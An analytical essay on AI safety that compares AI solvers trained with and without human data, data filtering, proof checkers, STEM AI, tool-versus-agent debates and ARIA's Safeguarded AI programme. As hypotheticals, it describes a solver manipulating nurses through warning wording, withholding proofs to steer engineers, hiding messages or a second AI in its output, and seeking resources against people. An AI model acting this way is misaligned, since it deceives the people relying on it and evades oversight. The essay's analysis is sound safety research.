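In natural science, a solver needs data about nature. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured. In an international test that year, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. Its training data described molecules, although researchers had chosen which ones to measure, and collecting the data took decades. AlphaFold produces predictions rather than proofs, so someone may still have to check a shape in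 a laboratory.

AlphaProof started with more human material. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero, with Lean taking the place of the game. Google DeepMind first trained it on text and code, then rewarded it for finding proofs that Lean accepted. According to a Nature Asia press release, it practised on 80 million automatically formalised statements. DAIR.AI's summary of the paper says that these came from about 1 million problems in ordinary language. A mistranslated problem does much less harm in training than in use, because AlphaProof can still practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

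Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four. *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) reports that the result took several days of computation, whereas contestants have nine hours.

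These olympiad scores are out of date. In early 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that two general language models, including OpenAI's o1, had solved none of their 50 geometry problems. In 2026, leading provers are built on general language models, including the one that uses Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI has not released the model behind its 722 mathematics manuscripts, so outsiders can't test how much it knows about people.

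| Solver | Main training material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Games against itself | Chess | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Measured protein structures | Predicting protein shapes | Median score of 92.4 out of 100 |
| Minimo (2024) | Axioms and its own statements | Elementary logic and arithmetic | Steady improvement on 45 theorems |
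| AlphaGeometry (2024) | 100 million synthetic examples | Olympiad geometry | 27 of 50 problems |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Text and code, then 80 million formal statements | Olympiad problems | 3 of 6 problems |
| AlphaGeometry 2 (2025) | About 300 million synthetic theorems; human mathematics for some of its models | Olympiad geometry | 42 of 50 problems |
| Prover using Fable 5 (2026) | Human writing and code | Statements from an industrial collection | 597 of 600 proved or refuted |

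The table shows that a solver can become extremely good at a closed task without any human writing, but not how good a broad solver could become that way. The solvers with the most human data are also among the newest, with larger models and more computing power, and most of the tasks are different. Minimo was a small research project, so its weak results may be due to its budget as much as its method.

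Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI might perform some tasks best by modelling people, even with a perfectly clear specification. In geometry, the comparison of the two 3.3-billion-parameter models counts against this. The rise of general language models fits it better, but they also gained from scale and from practice with proof checkers, so it isn't clear how much learning from human writing helped.

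### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

In their 2021 discussion, Garrabrant and Shah agreed that feedback on an AI's reasoning is one source of information about people. Developers can reward an AI for its results or for the steps that led to them. They can check results with a proof checker, the rules of a game or a laboratory measurement, so this kind of feedback can be nearly independent of people. But to judge whether a line of thought is sensible, someone has to apply their own sense of good reasoning, and neither man thought there was likely to be a neat standard that left people out.

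How much this matters depends on the task. Shah guessed that for a physics AI, feedback on the steps might multiply the information it receives about people by ten, a number he said he had made up. For a sales AI, he thought it might add 1 percent, because a pitch's results already depend on how people react. He had started the discussion believing that the task mattered more and the type of feedback less, but said this point had changed his mind.

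Training on results alone can be very inefficient. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, the solver has 10 options at each step, and only one sequence of choices works. If the checker judges only complete proofs, a solver that guesses will need about 10²⁰ attempts on average. If a teacher says after each step whether it was right, the solver can find the proof by trying at most 200 steps. Lean's kernel can't replace the teacher because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful, and a step such as adding 1 + 1 = 2 is always valid but rarely helps.

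A solver can get some of the help a teacher would give, namely feedback on individual steps, without relying on a person's opinion of its reasoning. Minimo starts with easy statements that it generates itself and uses its successes to learn which positions tend to lead to a proof. AlphaZero learns to evaluate chess positions in a similar way. The choice is therefore less stark in formal fields than the discussion between Garrabrant and Shah suggests. However, this method works only if the solver sometimes succeeds, and a difficult research question may not have a series of easier versions to practise on.

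Geometry has already produced a mild case of the alien reasoning that Garrabrant warned about. For one olympiad-level problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added more than a dozen points to the diagram, most of them the centres of circles. Chervonyi and colleagues call the additions very counter-intuitive at first sight. This did no harm, because people can follow the proof step by step without knowing how the system found them. Unfamiliar reasoning would matter more for a bridge whose specification left out some of what the engineers cared about. They would want to know why the solver had produced that design, and if it had been trained only on results, there might not be a reason they could recognise.

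Shah thought that learning general scientific reasoning without human guidance would need something like evolution, and that learning from people would be far easier. He pointed to AlphaFold as evidence that a system could do some scientific tasks without learning from people, but he would have bet against a general version. Garrabrant was less sure that there was so much to learn from human reasoning. He thought developers could build in some principles of good decision-making, and he wasn't too worried that using people as inspiration would reveal much about them.

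Even a solver with no knowledge of humans could learn about agents in general. AlphaZero, for instance, had to learn to beat an opponent that was trying to beat it. Garrabrant considered knowledge of agents less dangerous than a model of people, but still dangerous. He didn't know whether a very capable system could work without such knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

Developers could also train on human writing after removing the parts about people. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering on a different subject in *Deep Ignorance*, where they tried to produce language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They used another AI to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their strongest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main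 stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a second AI to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been discarded from the final stage.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they scored each answer to a question separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The filter worked less well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can compare the options and guess. The models showed no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The AI filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

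The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material fairly well, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail at least ten times sooner. The researchers also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, but this didn't reliably make the models more ignorant and often improved their scores.

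Filtering failed when the researchers gave the filtered model a passage containing the relevant information, because the model could find the answer there and use it. This partly helps a formally specified tool. Engineers could put a braking limit or a maximum dose in the specification, and a solver that knew nothing else about people could still use the number. But the solver would stay ignorant of people only as long as the engineers controlled what it read.

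Knowledge of people would probably be much harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Two other teams filtered out toxic or harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered text. Some psychology consists of precise facts, such as how many digits most people can remember. But most of what a model learns about people is probably more diffuse, since almost any story, complaint or product review shows what someone wanted or misunderstood. Fewer than one document in ten contained enough biology terms to trigger the filter, whereas a psychology list that included "want", "think" and "sorry" would flag a large part of the web.

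It might be easier to start with an empty training set and add only permitted material, such as formal proofs, physical measurements and code without comments. The training set would be much smaller, and a model trained on it couldn't follow instructions in English, but a formally specified tool doesn't need to. Some information about people would still get through. For example, a program for booking hospital appointments reveals something about patients even without its comments.

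The existing results don't show how much capability a solver would lose if it were built without learning from people. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology, not psychology, and none of the solvers in the table combines broad training in science or code with the removal of material about people. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

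### What a checker guarantees when the solver knows people

For now, the most capable solver will probably be a language model that has learned a great deal about people. That knowledge doesn't make its proofs less secure, so when the specification covers everything users care about, as it nearly does for a program that sorts numbers, keeping the solver ignorant of people would add little safety.

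Keeping the solver from learning about people would add more protection when the specification leaves choices open. Suppose a hospital asks for a program to control a drug pump, and the specification covers every dose but not the warnings on the screen. A solver that understood nurses could word the warnings so that busy staff would learn to ignore them, and its proof about the doses would still be valid.

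A solver can also influence people through what it fails to prove. Engineers choosing between two designs might ask for proofs of ten safety properties for each. If the solver returns ten valid proofs for one design and nine for the other, the engineers will probably choose the first, even if the solver could have found the missing proof. The checker would not detect this, because every proof it received is valid. The engineers could ask other solvers for the missing proof, which would help unless those solvers also failed or withheld it.

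AlphaGeometry's design suggests another precaution. Its language model contributes only the extra points, and the deduction engine works out the rest of the proof. If the model chooses one point from 1,000 possibilities, the choice carries about 10 bits, which leaves very little room for a message to the reader. Engineers could divide other tasks in the same way, with a language model supplying short hints and a simple program producing the output. This precaution is less effective when the model has to write the whole program, as it does in most of the 2026 work on verified software.

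## What a limited tool could achieve and whether developers would accept the limits

A solver that knows nothing about people may be weaker than one that learned from human writing, but this matters only if it is too weak for the work people need done. An AI that understood only chemistry couldn't help a marketing department, but it might find a cure for malaria. Supporters of limited AI hope that a few results like that would be worth more than broad ability. Sceptics doubt that such results would protect people from more dangerous kinds of AI, or that developers would stop at a limited system when they could build a general one.

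### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger assessed a similar system, which he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in these fields and inspect its internal workings to make sure it never modeled anything else. STEM AI is broader than a formally specified tool because it doesn't have to return proofs, but it avoids human models for the reasons Kumar and Garrabrant gave.

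Hubinger did not think this training would make the system safe by itself. The best possible solver of scientific problems would probably come into conflict with people, because more resources and less interference help with almost any goal. He thought developers might be able to prevent this, and that the absence of human models could make it much easier. Keeping the AI focused on science would not be quite enough, because it could create a second AI as part of a solution, and the second one might think about the outside world. A proof checker gives some protection, because if a solver hid a second AI inside a program, the proof would have to cover the whole program, including the second AI. But the second AI could still do anything the specification didn't forbid.

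He left open whether developers could train STEM AI as cheaply as competing systems. In 2020 he could cite only early results in theorem proving and protein folding. Both fields have advanced a great deal since then, but the leading provers are now built from general language models, and STEM AI could not be built that way.

One of his biggest doubts about STEM AI was its usefulness, since confinement to science could "massively limit the applicability" of an advanced AI. But he also thought that an AI doing purely scientific work, such as developing nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Developers who wanted AI for those gains might find STEM AI perfectly acceptable. The first to have it might also get so far ahead that they could afford to spend heavily on making other kinds of AI safe.

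However, STEM AI was the only one of the 11 proposals that could not help with that safety work. Its safety comes from never modeling people, but making AI do what people want requires modeling them. Hubinger feared that STEM AI would speed up technology, and so make advanced AI easier to build, without making that AI any safer. He suggested concentrating on applications that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but was unsure whether this would work.

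Not understanding people is a smaller drawback for formally specified tools. A solver doesn't need to understand people to prove that the software isolating a dangerous AI has no leaks, or that a chip enforces a limit on what programs can do. It still couldn't work out what goals the dangerous AI should have.

### Garrabrant's three claims

In his 2021 discussion with Shah, Garrabrant suggested that developers might be able to build a very capable AI that only solves physics problems. He thought such an AI might be safer than one that models people, and might be enough to "save the world", by which he meant getting humanity safely past the dangers of more powerful AI. He gave the claim about safety a moderate probability and the last claim a small one, but he thought all three together were likely enough to deserve a lot of attention.

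Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim, but small differences compound when every claim has to be true. Suppose one person gives each of the three claims a 40 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, and another gives each 25 percent. The first person would put the chance of all three at 6.4 percent and the second at 1.6 percent, a fourfold difference. Shah also thought that an alternative, training AI under close human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

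Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked from the audience what such a system would do. To him, an AI that couldn't deal with people seemed unable to compete with other AI or to work out how to make AI safe. The best example of a use so far had been Garrabrant's suggestion that it might invent a way to scan human brains. People could then simulate many human minds and have them work on AI safety. Another participant, Donald Hobson, imagined copies of AI safety researchers doing a hundred years of work in five minutes.

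Byrnes found the example helpful but wasn't fully convinced, and he asked for others. Garrabrant admitted that he had no good story consistent with known physics. Instead, he described an imaginary world where solving one mathematical puzzle would unlock unlimited computing power, so an AI that knew only mathematics would be enough. He argued that whether a limited AI is enough depends on which technologies are possible, and that general arguments about intelligence can't settle it. This is correct, but it gives no reason to think that a limited AI would be enough in our world.

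Brain scanning would also be hard to specify. One open problem listed in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* is how to tell an AI that a simulated person must not come out insane. A formal specification could require every simulated neuron to behave like the original within a small margin of error, but people would need to know how much error a mind can tolerate. If they got this wrong, the simulated researchers might be unreliable in ways that were hard to notice.

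Ben Pace, who was reading out the questions, thought that advanced technology could help in more ordinary ways. He compared it to inventing nuclear weapons in 1800. Shah replied that anyone who wasn't already powerful would find this hard to exploit. Another participant, Joe Collman, pointed out that someone who gained control of the world this way would still have to make AI safe afterwards. Shah said he would bet against the idea, though 99 percent confidence was probably a bit too high.

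### A question the user did not ask

Even correct scientific answers can do harm. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and soon everyone has cheap, clean power. But he never asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and nothing prompted the AI to mention it. Once other people work out how to do this, anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home.

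Nobody in this story has bad intentions, so restricting the AI to well-meaning users would not prevent what happens. Being able to reject a tool's output doesn't help either, because people can't take back a design after publishing it.

A formal specification has the same weakness. A user might require a design x to meet three conditions:

power(x) ≥ 10 kW, cost(x) ≤ £5,000, radiation(x) ≤ r

The missing condition would be something like

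energy released by m(x) in one second ≤ E, for every modification m in 𝓜

where 𝓜 contains every change that someone could make in a garage. Writing this condition takes no deep understanding of human wishes, but the user has to think of it. The world model must also cover what happens when people rebuild the machine, as well as when they use it normally.

Wentworth concluded that the more complex the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own model of what people want. This is almost the opposite of Kumar and Garrabrant's advice. An AI with a model of how people feel about bombs could have warned him, whereas nothing in a solver that modeled only physics would mark this fact as more important than any other.

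In the comments, a critic objected that no tool is completely safe, not even a knife. Supporters of tool AI usually claim only that a tool doesn't work against its users. The reply to the critic was that good design can prevent many user mistakes. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear as they landed because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. The designers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Designers have to get a safeguard like this right only once, while relying on users to be careful risks a mistake with every use.

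If each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a design with a catastrophic danger that the user overlooks, the chance of at least one such design after 10,000 requests is 63 percent. The critic expected people to become more careful over time, as they have with other technologies. If there were 10,000 requests a year and the risk of each halved every year, the expected number of disasters would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two. Two accidents would be an excellent record for table saws, but two disasters would be too many if each put instructions for a nuclear weapon on the internet.

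Formally specified tools could use a version of the rubber wheel. Experts could write the equivalent of a building code for energy devices, including a condition about modifications, and the checker could reject any design without a proof that it complied. The experts could still miss something, and their code might not cover a completely new kind of device.

### Competition from agents

In his 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Shah thought it was probably possible to build AI without human models, but that developers facing competition could accept the loss of performance only in special circumstances. One was very strong global coordination. The other was a single developer, or a group with shared aims, getting far ahead and then stopping everyone else from building more dangerous systems. In the second case, the AI would have to help its developers gain that position without predicting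 how society would react. People would have to come up with the plan, and the AI could supply only particular technologies. Shah thought this would be especially difficult, but said he had little beyond intuition to support that view.

Paul Christiano made a related argument on Arbital about AI that waits for people to set each goal. He thought it would be at "an incredible disadvantage" because the demand for human decisions could grow exponentially. If each decision requires advice from five AI systems, and each of those needs a human decision and advice from five more, then with three levels of advisers, one decision at the top leads to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 human decisions in total.

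Gwern argues that people will turn tools into agents because agents are better. Part of his argument is economic. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k)

The speedup can't exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. If human overseers take up half the time for each decision at a trading firm, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games.

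A proof checker weakens Gwern's argument, because people write the specification once and don't have to review every output. The argument still applies in full to investment advice or military plans, where someone has to judge each result. However, a system that carries out whatever the checker accepts, without human review, is no longer a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and its safety depends entirely on the specification and the world model.

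Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can by giving answers and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It should often be better, because it can choose what to study. Researchers who examine a medical trial's results as they arrive, for example, can often stop the trial after a fraction of the usual number of patients. In mathematics, a solver can get much of this benefit without acting on the outside world. AlphaProof chooses which steps to try and learns from the results, all inside Lean. A solver that studied diseases would eventually need experiments, and it would learn faster if it could order them itself.

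*Tools want to become agents* also argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the plan will probably use the AI itself, since the AI is one of those resources. A specification can forbid such plans only if its writers think to include the rule, and doing so may rule out the most effective plans.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured verified tools but made two objections to building them instead of general AI. He called the plan uncompetitive, because ordinary software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He also called tool AI unstable, because as soon as someone releases a tool, another person can ask it for the best action, in the form of robot commands, and run that request in a loop. Tallinn had warned Karnofsky of a similar problem in 2011.

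This loop is harder to build around a formally specified tool, because its user must supply a formal goal and a model of the robot's surroundings. "Make me rich" would not be a valid request. But someone who had both could write the loop in a few minutes. And if the solver is a general language model, they might skip the specification and ask the solver directly.

Developers also have a commercial reason to offer agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

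### Proposals to allow only tools

All of these arguments about competition assume that developers are free to build agents. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, two of the founders of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, want governments to stop developers from building general AI that people can't control, but to let them build powerful tools. If this rule held everywhere, a company that built tools would not lose business to rivals with agents. This is the strong coordination that Shah described, so the disagreement is largely about whether governments can achieve it.

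One way to enforce such a rule is to limit computing power, as Aguirre has proposed. *Taking control* (2023) argues for limits on the grounds that the danger comes mainly from building ever larger and more autonomous systems. The limits would affect only the few dangerous systems that rely on advanced hardware. Companies at the frontier would have to show that their systems were safe, and an international laboratory would do the most advanced safety research. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips, which would run only code that came with a valid proof, could also enforce the rule.

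Inspectors can measure computing power, but they can't tell from it whether a system is a tool. The best theorem provers rely on large general models, so a limit low enough to prevent dangerous agents might also prevent the best solvers. A higher limit would let people turn those solvers into agents by running them in a loop. Governments would also need rules about how people use large models, and those would be much harder to enforce because a loop takes only a few lines of code.

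Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose a less restrictive non-agent in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would only estimate how probable something is, given what is known. It would have no freedom to choose its output because only the best estimate is permitted, much as a solver might be required to return only a unique solution. But Scientist AI can take questions that nobody has formally specified, and it isn't barred from learning about people, so it avoids much of the limit that Shah described. The drawback is that users would have no proof that an estimate was correct. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up science, to help build more intelligent AI safely, and as a guardrail for other AI systems that may be unsafe. Competing developers could adopt the guardrail more easily because they would not have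 to give up agents.

### How much work a checker could cover

Developers would accept the limits more readily if formal tools could do most of the work that customers pay for. Gwern's formula gives a rough estimate of how much these tools could raise output. If a checker can confirm the results of half of a company's work, and AI does that half with almost no human labor, output per worker can at most double. If the share is 20 percent, the gain is at most 25 percent. A general agent that could do 90 percent of the work, even without proofs, would allow a tenfold increase.

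To measure the checkable share of current work properly, researchers would have to decide what counts as checkable, since proof, automatic testing and a quick look by an expert would give very different totals. They would also have to divide jobs into tasks, because many jobs are only partly checkable. Even then, the measure would leave out the value of new products, such as a cure for malaria, which would be worth far more than the wages of the chemists who now look for one.

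Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA gives some figures for value, but they don't measure this share. In choosing projects, the programme targets applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, such as balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials. If each of the 39 possible applications listed in the thesis were worth £500 million a year, the total would be about £20 billion, or less than 1 percent of the UK economy. This calculation is very crude, since the list is only illustrative and some benefits, such as preventing attacks, are hard to price. But it suggests that formal tools could be very valuable and still leave most of the economy to other kinds of AI.

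### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, set out to test some of these ideas in practice. According to Ammann, it originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper would check the AI's outputs as the guaranteed safe AI framework describes.

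The programme had three parts. One would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. The last would apply the results to real industries.

In 2025 ARIA chose nine teams for the applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one that works on the electricity grid. Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries could help balance supply and demand if AI coordinated them, but the researchers say grid operators have not adopted the most promising method because it lacks safety guarantees. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and began working with industrial partners. This suggests interest in verified tools, but much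 of the evidence comes from researchers whom ARIA was paying to develop them, and it doesn't show how much a grid operator would pay for a guarantee.

In November 2025, ARIA published an interview explaining why it had dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer suggested stopping immediately. ARIA decided instead to broaden the tools so that leading AI models could use them.

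In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications such as grids, although existing projects could finish. Ammann's programme explained that it had originally planned to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI to the public than a general chatbot. That plan relied partly on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis the programme now considered "falsified". A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, not from the same or a similar AI that anyone can use without one.

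Ammann took over as director and confirmed the new direction in her thesis of May 2026, moving the £18 million to the tools. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

These decisions are weak evidence about what gatekeepers could do technically, because ARIA changed course before anyone had built the full system. They are better evidence about strategy. General AI improved faster than a specialised project could be set up, and agreement to restrict it looked less likely than before, much as one would expect from Shah's argument. The programme still includes formal verification, but its purpose is now to help protect everyone else from the most powerful AI with verified software, rather than to control that AI with a gatekeeper.

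Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A firewall is also unusually easy to specify, because engineers can define which messages may pass without describing what people want from a water supply. But it would not stop an AI from persuading an employee to give it a password.

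The need for secure software became much more visible in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Two days later, the British government announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release. It also announced investment in AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Finding and fixing flaws is usually quicker than proving that none of a certain kind remain, so this demand for security won't automatically become demand for proofs.

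ARIA is now trying to show that proofs can keep up. Ammann's programme accepts proposals to build security-critical software that is ready for real use and has machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Teams must state which attacks they considered and what they assumed, and they must use AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. As of autumn 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call, so it had no results from these attacks.
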